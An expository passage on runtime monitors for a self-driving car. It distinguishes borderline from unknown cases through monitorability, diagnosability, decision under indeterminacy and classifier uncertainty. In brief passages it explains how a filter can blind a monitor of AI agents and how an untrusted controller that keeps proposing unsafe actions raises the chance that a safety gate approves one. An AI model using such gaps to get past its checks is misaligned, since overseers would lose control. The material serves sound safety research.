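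The second recording covered 14 beats of a heart's electrical activity. With a fifth of the values off by up to 20%, the algebraic monitor still found the beats without error, while the interval method's output became less and less certain and included many false beats. After a burst of missing values, the interval method never recovered, whereas the algebraic monitor output "?" around the gap and then resumed. Each reading took an average of 25 milliseconds to process in the emissions test and 97 in the heartbeat test. The heartbeat time would barely fit into a car's schedule of ten steps a second, though the program was a prototype on an ordinary computer.

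### Objections to the extra verdicts

A critic can object that the safety team chose the limits of 0 and 30 itself, so the monitor now has two arbitrary lines instead of one. Lawry's answer is to treat the limits as uncertain as well. For "short", he would spread probability over a person's height and over both of the heights at which the word's status changes. He calls this an epistemic stance, in which a speaker acts as if there were a correct way to read the word without claiming, as Williamson does, that a precise boundary really exists.

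This removes the sudden jump at 30 centimetres, but the resulting beliefs don't show whether the doubt is about the word or the scene. Suppose the team thinks the upper limit is equally likely to be 20 or 30. The woman at 25 is then clearly on the roadway with probability 0.5 and borderline with probability 0.5, so the beliefs are 0.5 and 1. Now keep the limit at 30 and suppose a tracker gives equal probability to a man's foot being at 25 or at 45. The beliefs about him are also 0.5 and 1, but a better sensor could remove only the doubt about his position. The log therefore has to store the two kinds of uncertainty separately, or at least keep the measured interval next to the pair.

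A possible-status set can also be wrong, because it excludes statuses based on an interval that may not contain the true position. If the sensor's intervals contain the true position 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three intervals in a three-step record contain it only about 73% of the time. A log entry of {borderline} looks more final than "?", so an engineer is more likely to believe it when the interval is wrong.

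A car's planner can treat several of the seven outputs alike. For {false}, the car drives on. For {borderline} and {false, borderline}, it follows the team's policy for people at the kerb. The other four sets contain "true", and the cautious response is to slow down. The monitor can still log the exact set, which takes three bits per statement per step.

The weak point of this scheme is the cautious response, because the monitor reports {false, true} at every parked van that hides part of the lane. A car that slowed equally for all of them would be tiresome to ride in or drive behind. To slow more for some vans than for others, the planner needs the probability that somebody is hidden behind each van, which is hard to estimate for an individual van.

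## What can more sensing, waiting, data or a new definition resolve?

An engineer who wants fewer "?" verdicts can add sensors, wait for more of the trace, collect data, or rewrite the requirement. Which of these helps depends on the cause of the "?". This section tests them on four cases: the patch of road behind the van, an event that has not happened yet, an internal fault that leaves the car's signals unchanged, and the woman straddling the kerb.

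### Looking again

Under the safety team's rule from the previous section, a person whose leading foot is between 0 and 30 centimetres past the kerb edge is a borderline case. If a first reading places the woman's foot between −20 and 50 centimetres past the edge, all three statuses are possible. A second reading of 10 to 50 centimetres rules out "false". A third reading of 20 to 28 centimetres rules out "true" and leaves the possible-status set {borderline}.

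No later reading can change this set if she stands still and the sensors are sound, meaning that every interval they report contains her true position. A sound reading can only rule out positions, and therefore statuses, but it can't rule out the last status because her true position always remains. The set for the hidden patch, {false, true}, has two members, so the right reading would remove one and settle the verdict.

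Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the exact condition for a reading to be the right one. He writes about monitors for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to use, but the condition is general. What a monitor observes is sufficient for a question if any two histories that look the same to the monitor also have the same answer:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

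Here τ and τ′ are any two histories that can occur, obs(τ) is what the monitor observes of τ, and b(τ) is the correct answer for τ. An exact monitor exists if and only if b(τ) = b(τ′) whenever obs(τ) = obs(τ′). The condition is necessary because a monitor that works from observations alone must give equal observations equal answers. It is sufficient because, when all histories with the same observation share an answer, a monitor can return that answer.

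In one of Ferrando's examples, the requirement concerns where an agent sends its reports, but a filter removes the destination before the monitor sees the event. A report to an approved address then looks the same as a report to a stranger, so no monitor behind the filter can judge both correctly. Rejecting every report would be safe but would also stop the legitimate ones. Filtering can also make an old approval look recent, for example when an approval is valid for six observations and the filter drops routine messages.

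The car's camera fails the condition at the van because it records the same image whether or not somebody is there. More images from the same spot would not help, but one from the far pavement would.

The woman's position meets Ferrando's condition for the team's three-status rule, since two people with their feet in the same place have the same status. On Williamson's view, it also meets the condition for the plain question of whether she is on the roadway, because English draws the line in one place and two people at the same position are on the same side of it. Ferrando warns that his condition is about information, not about how to build a monitor. The kerb is an extreme case of this on Williamson's view, because an exact monitor exists as a mathematical function from positions to answers, but no engineer could identify that function. On Fine's view, the plain question has no yes-or-no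 answer for her position to determine.

Sensors often carry a little information about a hidden place, such as a faint radar echo from under the van. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what a safety gate can do with it. Their gate approves or rejects actions that an untrusted controller proposes. For two situations that require different safe decisions,

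α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In this formula, α is the risk that the gate approves something unsafe, and 1 − β is how often it approves the useful action when that action is safe. δ measures how much the sensor readings differ between the two situations. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any event the sensors could report differs between them.

Suppose the gate may let the car pass at full speed in at most 1% of cases where somebody is behind the van. If the readings are the same with and without a person, δ is 0, and the same 1% limit applies when nobody is there. If the radar raises δ to 0.6, the limit for cases where nobody is there rises to 61%. If δ stays at 0 however the car probes, more readings don't help.

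Submitting more proposals to the gate without new information can make an unsafe action more likely. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly approves each unsafe action 5% of the time, with independent errors. If a planner proposes ten unsafe manoeuvres in turn and carries out the first that the gate approves, the chance that it carries out an unsafe one is 40%. With fifty proposals, the chance is 92%.

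### Waiting for more of the trace

When a verdict depends on what happens next, the monitor can wait. For the braking rule the wait is short, because one second after a pedestrian appears, the car has either braked or not. Bollig also proves that once his monitors give a verdict of true or false, later observations never change it.

He calls a requirement monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. The braking rule is monitorable because the car could always fail to brake for the next pedestrian. A trace is called "ugly" if no continuation would produce a definite verdict, and after such a trace the monitor outputs "?" forever.

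The table applies Bollig's classification to five requirements, where c stands for "the car cleans its camera lens" and h for "the headlights are on".

| Requirement | What a finite trace can establish | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|
| Always h | That it is false | Yes |
| Eventually c | That it is true | Yes |
| c infinitely often | Nothing | No |
| c at the next step, or c infinitely often | That it is true, but only if c holds at the next step | No |
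| Eventually c, or always h | That it is true | Yes |

No finite trace can settle "c infinitely often", so the verdict stays "?" however long the monitor runs. Whatever has happened so far, the car could clean its lens at every later step, which would satisfy the requirement, or never clean it again, which would violate it.

The requirement "c at the next step, or c infinitely often" is true if the car cleans its lens at the next step. If it doesn't, the rest of the trace is ugly. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls a requirement weakly monitorable if at least one trace is not ugly, so this requirement is weakly monitorable.

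Even a monitorable requirement may never get a verdict on a particular run. Suppose the headlights go off once and the car never cleans its lens. The run violates "eventually c, or always h", but no monitor can report this, because the car could always clean its lens later. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) objects to the usual definition because it guarantees only that a verdict is possible. The paper's own definition guarantees that a monitor will detect either every violation or every satisfaction. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) compares several rival definitions and calls the meaning of "monitorable" a "murky question".

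A verdict can also arrive late. The monitors of Bauer and colleagues give a verdict as soon as the trace determines one, but for some expressive timed logics no program can always do this. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* therefore allows monitors that may give a verdict late but never give a wrong one.

The engineer can often repair an unmonitorable requirement by adding a deadline. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) shows that rules like "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" stay at "?" forever because they have no time limit. If the braking rule said "eventually brakes" instead of "brakes within one second", a car that drove through a crowd without braking would not have violated it yet, because it could still brake later.

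Knowledge about the system can also make a verdict possible. Gorostiaga and Sánchez note in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts* that some requirements become monitorable once engineers make an assumption about what the system can do. For example, if they assume that the cleaning pump never works again after it reports a certain failure, the monitor can conclude from that report that "c infinitely often" is false.

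Waiting sometimes settles a hidden fact about the past too. Suppose the car sees the whole area around the van one second after passing it, and nobody on foot moves faster than three metres a second. If nobody is within three metres of the patch, and there is no van door or gap through which a person could have left, the patch was empty when the car passed. If the car sees the area only a minute later, an empty street doesn't settle whether someone was there, because they could have walked away.

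Waiting does not help with the woman in case B. If she steps into the lane, she becomes a clear case at a later step, but her status at the earlier step stays the same. For the whole drive, Gorostiaga and Sánchez describe a monitor as reaching its verdict by ruling out the other possible verdicts one at a time. Under "no pedestrian is ever on the roadway", a borderline step rules out "satisfied", but the monitor cannot rule out "violated" while the car is still driving, because somebody may yet walk into the lane. It therefore cannot reach "borderline" as a final verdict during the drive.

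### Faults that leave no trace

Bollig's example of an error that never shows up in the signals tests what sensing and waiting can resolve together. He calls a system diagnosable if the observer always knows, within a fixed number of steps after an error, that it has occurred. His four example systems all repeat a routine signal until something goes wrong.

| What the observer sees when an error occurs | When the observer can know of it |
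|---|---|
| The routine signal during the error and one step after, then a different signal for ever | After two steps |
| No signal during the error, then the routine signal for ever | At once |
| The routine signal for any finite number of steps, then a different signal for ever | Eventually, but with no limit on the delay |
| The routine signal for ever | Never |

Engineers can find out at design time whether a system is diagnosable within D steps. It is not diagnosable within D steps exactly when two of its runs look the same to the observer, but one contains an error at least D steps old and the other contains none. Bollig states that a program can check this in polynomial time. The check applies Ferrando's condition to the question "has there been an error?".

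A single observer can detect errors within D steps if and only if it can confirm, D steps later, that no error occurred. So if an error never affects the signals, the observer can't confirm that the car is healthy either. Several observers who don't share what they see can be able to detect every error but unable to confirm that there was none. Suppose every fault causes a flicker one step later in either the front camera or the rear camera, and each camera has its own monitor. One of the monitors will detect any fault. But a monitor that detects no flicker can't rule out one in the other camera, so neither monitor can confirm that there was no fault. Merging the two logs solves the problem without a new sensor.

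In the system whose routine signal never changes, the error either occurred or did not, and the model defines "error" clearly. Yet the verdict remains "?" whatever the monitor reads and however long it waits. A "?" that remains after every available measurement therefore doesn't prove vagueness. A better test is whether any possible inquiry would have settled the question, which is the test for absolute borderline cases. A probe on the right circuit would have shown whether the internal fault occurred, but no inquiry would have settled the case of the woman at the kerb.

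Some designers want a system to keep observers from answering certain questions. Bollig calls a system opaque if an observer can never know that a secret event has happened, and his example is the undetectable-error system with the error renamed as a secret. A company that strips identifying details from its driving logs is also trying to make some questions unanswerable, though its safety investigators may later need the answers.

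### Evidence about how people use the words

Data can help with the van, the open future and the internal fault, but only by supplying probabilities. If a fleet's records show a person behind one parked van in a thousand, the planner can choose a sensible speed. The patch behind this van is still either occupied or empty, and the records don't show which. Inspections of other cars can give a fault rate, but they don't show whether this car had the fault.

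For a borderline case, the relevant data are about language. If a careful survey found that hardly any English speaker counts a person as on the roadway when most of the body is over the pavement, that would be a good reason to drop the line 30 centimetres back from the three candidate lines for "on the roadway". The woman would then be off the roadway on both remaining lines, so "she is on the roadway" would be false by Fine's rule. The man beside her, whose centre is 10 centimetres past the kerb, would remain a borderline case.

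The survey showed that she had been a clear case all along and that the team had drawn the borderline zone too wide. If it had found speakers divided over her, more responses would only have measured the division more precisely. With a third of speakers counting her as on the roadway, a sample of 30 would estimate that share with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 3,000 with an error of about 1 point. As the sample grows, the estimate settles near one third, not 0 or 1.

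An epistemicist expects less from the survey, since on Williamson's view even complete records of how people speak would not reveal the line.

### What a stipulation changes

Suppose the team now adopts the centre rule. The woman's centre is 5 centimetres short of the kerb line, so p is false, the car kept the rule, and the "?" disappears. Supervaluationists and epistemicists agree on this verdict but disagree about what the team has done.

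| Question | Supervaluationist | Epistemicist |
|---|---|---|
| Was she on the roadway in the ordinary sense? | Neither true nor false | True or false, but nobody can know which |
| What does the centre rule do? | It selects one admissible line out of several | It replaces a line in an unknown place with one in a known place |
| Can it reverse an answer that was already correct? | Not if the new line is admissible | Yes, for anyone between the old line and the new one |
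| Did the car break the original requirement? | Still neither | Still unknown |

If the English line is at +3 centimetres, as in the invented figure from earlier, people at +1 and +2 are off the roadway in English but on it under the centre rule. The epistemicist thinks that such reversals probably happen whenever a team stipulates a line, and that nobody can list them. A supervaluationist thinks nothing is reversed at those positions, because English had left them open. On both views, the log should record which version of the requirement produced each verdict, because a verdict under the new rule does not show whether a past drive complied with the old one.

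A new definition doesn't help with the hidden patch, because the meaning of the word was never the problem there. It can help with an open future by adding a deadline. For the undetectable fault, the engineer could redefine "fault" as "a change in the signal". The monitor could then reach a verdict, but not on the question she cared about.

Stipulated definitions are also not fully exact. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012) defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition" of the quantity. It is the smallest uncertainty anyone can achieve in practice, and any change in the detail of the definition changes it.

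The centre rule measures a distance from "the kerb line", but many kerbstones have a rounded edge. If the curve is 2 centimetres wide, the line could be anywhere within it, and even a laser accurate to a millimetre can't give the distance more exactly than that. A man whose centre is over the curve is still a borderline case, so the new rule shrinks the borderline zone from 60 centimetres to 2 but doesn't remove it. The team could measure from the vertical face of the stone instead, which would leave a smaller uncertainty on chipped or leaning stones.

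Metrologists count looseness in a quantity's definition as a kind of measurement uncertainty, along with instrument error. This is convenient for someone who needs a single error bar, but a monitor that logged only the combined error in centimetres would no longer distinguish unknown cases from borderline ones.

### What a measurement is worth

An observation is worth making only if it could change what the car does. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to needless braking and a loss of 10 to failing to brake for a pedestrian on the roadway, and the statement "a pedestrian is on the roadway" is equally likely to be true or false.

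| Choice | Cost if true | Cost if false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drive on | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Sense perfectly, then choose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without more information, the car should brake, at an expected loss of 0.5. A perfect sensor would reduce that loss to 0, so the sensor is worth 0.5.

If the probability that somebody is there is q, the expected loss is 1 − q from braking and 10q from driving on. Perfect sensing is worth the smaller of the two. Its value is highest, at about 0.91, when q is 1/11 and the two losses are equal. For an ordinary van with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden pedestrian, it is worth 0.01, which is a good reason not to stop and look behind every van.

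An imperfect sensor can be worth nothing, because its report may not change what the car should do. In the 50% case, if a sensor that is right 90% of the time reports nobody, there is still a 10% chance that somebody is there. The expected loss is 0.9 for braking and 1 for driving on, so the car should brake whatever the sensor reports. If the sensor is right 95% of the time, the expected loss after a report of nobody is 0.95 for braking and 0.5 for driving on, so the car should drive on. The sensor reports nobody half the time, so it is worth half the difference, 0.225.

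Now suppose the car's sensors have already established that the woman's foot is 25 centimetres past the kerb edge. Another measurement will return 25 and won't change what the car does, so its value is 0. If it takes a tenth of a second that the car needs for braking, its value is negative. An epistemicist who thinks that "she is on the roadway" has an even chance of being true would value knowing the answer at 0.5, but no sensor can supply it.

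### Acting on a borderline case

The car still has to brake or drive on. Robert Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) is about how someone should choose when the outcome depends on a question with no settled answer. In his example, a man called Alpha enters a machine that changes its occupant so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who walks out, is Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha, who cares only about himself, pays now and gives up a last party.

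| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of survival, he could average each row, and investing would have the higher average, 0 against −40. But here he has no chances to average over, because no further fact determines which column applies.

Williams works with precisifications, which he calls sharpenings. Under a rule called Caprice, an action is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, with the probability of each action matching the share of sharpenings that favour it. He aims to work out what kind of mind would make this behaviour reasonable, and doesn't claim to prove that it is the right way to behave.

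The woman is on the roadway under one of the three candidate lines and off it under the other two. Under Caprice, the car may either brake or drive on. Under Randomize, it brakes with a probability of one in three. Few safety engineers would approve of that probability, because the penalties of 1 and 10 affect which action is best under each line but not how likely the car is to brake.

Later choices have to fit earlier ones. If Alpha invests and then sells the investment back at a loss, he has made a mistake on every sharpening, even though each step was the best on one of them. Williams therefore keeps a list of sharpenings and deletes those on which the latest action was not the best. If the car drives past the woman without braking, it deletes the line 30 centimetres back. When it then meets the man whose centre is 10 centimetres past the kerb, two lines remain and he counts as on the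 roadway under one of them, so the chance of braking is one half, down from two thirds before the deletion. A car that chose afresh ten times a second would be very uncomfortable to ride in, so some rule of this kind seems necessary.

The theory also forbids compromise. Williams imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. The doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If they merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But on the sharpening where the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best, and on the one where the patient is dead, no treatment is best. The cheap treatment is best on neither sharpening, so the theory forbids it.

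The same reasoning applies to slowing down. Suppose slowing down carries a penalty of 0.2 if nobody is on the roadway and 2 if somebody is. With a 10% chance of a person behind the van, the average penalty is 0.38 for slowing down, 0.9 for braking and 1 for driving on, so the car should slow down. For the woman at the kerb, braking is best on one line, driving on is best on the other two, and slowing down is best on none.

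A coin toss is forbidden for the same reason. Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to let a coin decide, and on each sharpening the coin toss is worse than doing the right thing. This is awkward for a programmer, because a planner that calls a random-number generator looks very much like one that tosses a coin. She could follow Caprice alone, picking one line in advance and keeping to it, but that amounts to stipulating the line.

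Most drivers would slow down for the woman, and Williams's theory doesn't affect the good reasons for doing so. She may step into the lane in the next second, which is an open future and not a borderline case, and the car can weigh that risk in the ordinary way. Whether the car would hit her also depends on distances and speeds, not on the phrase "on the roadway". The car's planner can therefore usually act on the physical risk and leave the vague phrase to the monitor. Alpha can't avoid the indeterminacy in this way, because survival, the thing he cares about, is itself indeterminate.

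When a choice does depend on the phrase, the car can follow a more cautious rule. Williams mentions the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of choosing the permissible action with the best worst case, and suggests that following it may be a way to avoid being reckless. The worst-case loss is 1 for braking and 10 for driving on, so under this rule the car brakes.

Philosophers have not settled on a theory of how to act under indeterminacy. Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, raises objections to Williams's account and denies that rationality includes any basic requirement of consistency over time. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of when an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing, and offers two others. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, surveys three kinds of theory for moral choices and picks the best version of each.

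### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Hidden object | Open future | Undetectable fault | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensing | Settles it if the new reading differs between an occupied and an empty patch | Cannot observe what has not happened | Fails with the present signals, and works only if engineers add a sensor that responds to the fault | Leaves {borderline} unchanged |
| Waiting | Settles it if the car sees the area soon enough afterwards | Settles rules with a deadline, but never "infinitely often" | Fails however long the monitor waits | Leaves this step unchanged, though a later step may be clear |
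| More data | Gives a probability | Gives a forecast | Gives a fault rate | May show that the team drew the borderline zone too wide |
| New definition | Does not help | Can add a deadline | Can only substitute a different question | Settles it for the new requirement, apart from any definitional uncertainty |

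## Can a trained classifier tell an ambiguous case from an unfamiliar one?

A classifier that has learned "on the roadway" from labelled images might give a scene a score of 0.5 for two different reasons. People who labelled similar scenes may have split evenly, as they could over someone astride the kerb. Or the scene may be unlike anything in the training set, such as a man in a carnival costume, in which case the score means very little. More labelled images would help the classifier with people in costumes, but would only confirm that labellers disagree about people astride the kerb.

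Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty "aleatoric" if it would remain after unlimited training data, and "epistemic" if more data would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about the rain is aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20% but she is unsure of that figure because she lacks data, the extra uncertainty is epistemic.

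### Dividing the uncertainty into two parts

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. To divide it, engineers often train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Then

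entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the networks.

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which measures how much we would expect to learn from the label about which network to trust.

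Here is an example with two networks and invented scores for "on the roadway".

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the middle of the lane | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Person astride the kerb, on whom labellers split evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man in an unfamiliar costume | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

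The person at the kerb and the man in the costume have the same average score and the same total entropy, so only comparing the networks' scores tells them apart. This works only if the networks disagree about unfamiliar images. If both gave the costume a score of 0.97, the total entropy would be 0.19 bits, and all of it would be classed as aleatoric.

### Why this is not the split between unknown and borderline

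Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only in the sense that more training images of the same kind will not reduce it. Suppose a blurred image shows a man standing in the middle of the lane. If a man on the pavement could produce the same blur, more blurred training images will not help the classifier tell where he is. The uncertainty is aleatoric for that camera, but a better camera would remove it. The uncertainty about the woman in case B is aleatoric for every camera, even when the image is sharp.

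| Scene | Machine-learning category | Unknown or borderline | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image of a man in the middle of the lane | Aleatoric for this camera | Unknown | A better camera |
| Sharp image of the woman astride the kerb | Aleatoric for every camera | Borderline | A stipulation |
| Sharp image of a man in an unfamiliar costume, in the middle of the lane | Epistemic | Unknown to the monitor, though obvious to a bystander | More training images |
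| Sharp image of a woman with one foot on a new kind of electric skateboard, when the question is whether she is a pedestrian | Epistemic at first, then aleatoric once labellers have seen many such images and split | Borderline | A stipulation |

Each machine-learning category therefore contains both unknown and borderline cases. Even a classifier that separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty perfectly would put the blurred man and the woman at the kerb in the same category.

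A classifier can also appear nearly certain about an unknown case, such as the hidden patch behind the van. If it learned from a fleet's records that one parked van in a thousand hides a person, it would give this van a score of 0.001, which has an entropy of about 0.01 bits.

### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothes

An early test used pictures much simpler than street scenes. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, used a generative network to blend pairs of real handwritten digits into ambiguous ones. They took several labels for each blend from other networks' predictions, not from people. They then trained classifiers on 60,000 blends and 60,000 ordinary digits. For unfamiliar images, they used small pictures of clothes, which were not in the training data.

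The entropy of a single network's output separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. For the clothes, it could be anywhere from low to high, because training had not constrained the network's output on such images.

Mukhoti and colleagues therefore added a second measure. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before classifying it, and they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the lists for each digit. A new image has a high density if its list falls well within one of these distributions. The densities of digits and clothes did not overlap when the network was constrained to keep different images apart in its internal representation. They overlapped in two networks without the constraint, because these networks can map a shoe to the same place as a digit.

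Density doesn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so the method also uses entropy, but it checks density first. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and the monitor should ignore the entropy. Otherwise, the entropy shows whether the image is ambiguous. When the researchers trained on larger shares of the data, the density rose and the entropy stayed about the same, as expected from the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

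The order matters for a team deciding which images to label next. In one experiment, a network was first trained on 20 labelled digits, and five more were added in each round from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Selecting digits by density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits, while selecting by entropy never gave more than about 50%. A road team that sent its highest-entropy images to labellers might spend its budget on ambiguous images, such as people standing astride a kerb.

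Clothes are easy to tell from digits. The method did much less well on photographs of objects from outside the training categories, and street scenes are much more like photographs than like digits. A common score for such tests is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. On the photographs, with one standard network, density scored 59% and entropy 51%. The digit test also had no blurred or hidden digits, so "ambiguous" there means something close to borderline.

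### The two estimates rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, checked whether the division works on a larger scale. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories, though one method would not run reliably on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can divide, and for each of these they compared how the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the same images.

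On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve, where 1 means they rank the images identically. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. An image with a high aleatoric estimate therefore nearly always had a high epistemic estimate too, so the second estimate added very little information.

Some correlation between ambiguity and unfamiliarity is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in the ImageNet training data and networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, so most of the problem comes from the formulas used to estimate the two.

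They also tested each kind of uncertainty with its own task. For epistemic uncertainty, the methods had to detect photographs corrupted enough to reduce the network's accuracy by 27%. The best method measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training categories, but it had trained on corruption of that severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The density method from the digits experiment came last, scoring 67.5% where guessing gives 50%.

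The researchers compared each method's estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with how much human labellers disagreed about the same photographs. Almost all the methods had rank correlations with this disagreement between 0.37 and 0.46. The method that did best on the corruption task had almost no correlation with it, which the researchers count as a strength. When they paired that method's estimates with an ordinary network's uncertainty score, the correlation between the two was only 0.15. Pairing two specialised estimates looks more promising than dividing one estimate in two.

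But even a perfect pair would not separate unknown from borderline. A corrupted photograph of an ordinary dog is unfamiliar to a network trained only on good photographs, and it also contains less information about the dog. Adding thousands of corrupted photographs to the training set would make such images familiar to the network but would not restore the missing information. Human labellers can disagree because a photograph is poor or because the category is vague, and the test counts both kinds of disagreement as aleatoric.

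### Reducible by what?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the terms cause some of the confusion. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, the uncertainty a model would have with unlimited data, and the average entropy in the formula above. These can all have different values.

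Their alternative defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the action that looks best on current beliefs. With the earlier losses of 1 for needless braking and 10 for a missed pedestrian, uncertainty is 0.5 when the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, and 0.9 when that probability is 0.1. For this car, a probability of 0.1 is therefore more uncertain than a probability of 0.5, although its entropy is less than half as large.

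On this account, how much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, how the model learns, and how the team gathers data. A fleet that drives only by day could collect images indefinitely without reducing the model's uncertainty about pedestrians at night.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that the terms of the entropy formula only estimate what more data would do, and the estimates can be poor. For example, suppose a classifier has no labels for a new kind of scene and treats every share of labellers saying "on the roadway", from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Its average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy over all the shares is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits as the epistemic part.

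| What labellers would in fact do | Estimated reducible part | Actual reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same label | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Split evenly | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |

Without any labels, the formula gives the same answer for a clear case and an evenly split one. In the simple models that Bickford Smith and colleagues tested, the errors shrank as observations increased from 1 to 1,000. The estimates are therefore least reliable for unfamiliar scenes, where they would be most useful to a monitor.

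The epistemic term is still useful for choosing which images to label. In their experiments it led to better classifiers than total entropy did, even though it was often a worse estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest this is because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next label, which is what a team needs to know when choosing its next batch of images.

### Two labels for each image

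If each training image has only one label, it is generally impossible to measure, without assumptions, how far a classifier's scores are from the true share of labellers who would choose each label. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, avoid the problem by collecting labels from two people for each image. They train a network to predict the first label, and then the second after seeing the first. They compare seeing the first label to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

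Let p be the probability that the network gives to a label, and p′ the probability that it gives to the same label after learning that one person chose it. The estimated variance of the true share around p is

p × (p′ − p).

Suppose a network predicts heads with probability 0.5. If it can recognise a fair coin, seeing one toss land heads doesn't change its prediction for the next, so p′ is also 0.5 and the variance is 0. If instead it can't distinguish a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time, a first toss of heads means the coin is probably the 90% one, and p′ rises to 0.82. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the difference between the network's prediction and the true probability for either coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that the method gives the right variance on average whenever the network's predictions about pairs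 are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies.

They tested it on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. They trained and tuned the networks on half of the photographs and used the other half to compare each method's estimated error with the actual squared difference between the network's scores and the share of labellers who chose each category. In a harder version of the task, they added categories so that labels varied more, and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each image so that the network learned less.

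| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of labels (best network) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Assuming that every image has one right label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble's estimate of its error stayed at 0.014 while the actual error nearly tripled. If we assume that each image has one right label, we count all disagreement between people as the network's ignorance and greatly overestimate the error.

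A road team could adapt this method to separate unknown cases from borderline ones, as long as the labellers see more than the classifier does. For example, the classifier could get the rainy image from case C while two labellers separately look at a sharp image of the same moment from another camera.

| What the blurred or sharp image leaves open | p for "on the roadway" | p′ after one such label | Variance |
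|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image of the woman astride the kerb, whom a third of labellers count as on the roadway | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Smear that is equally likely to be a person clearly on or clearly off the roadway | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Smear that is equally likely to be clearly on, clearly off, or astride the kerb like the woman | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

One label doesn't help predict the next for the woman, but it helps a great deal for the smear, because both labellers can see where the person is. If they had to work from the smeared image, each would be guessing, so one label would not help predict the other and the variance would be 0 for the smear too.

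Johnson and colleagues studied this kind of gap in a simulated world where agents can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. Part of the lake is unsafe. The experts who gave the demonstrations always knew which part, but the network could see it only half the time. When the unsafe part was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake that might have been fatal and chose safe ones.

A large variance doesn't show whether the camera missed something or the network learned badly. The theorem also covers only images like those used for training and calibration, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the carnival costume.

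### Which disagreements discussion can settle

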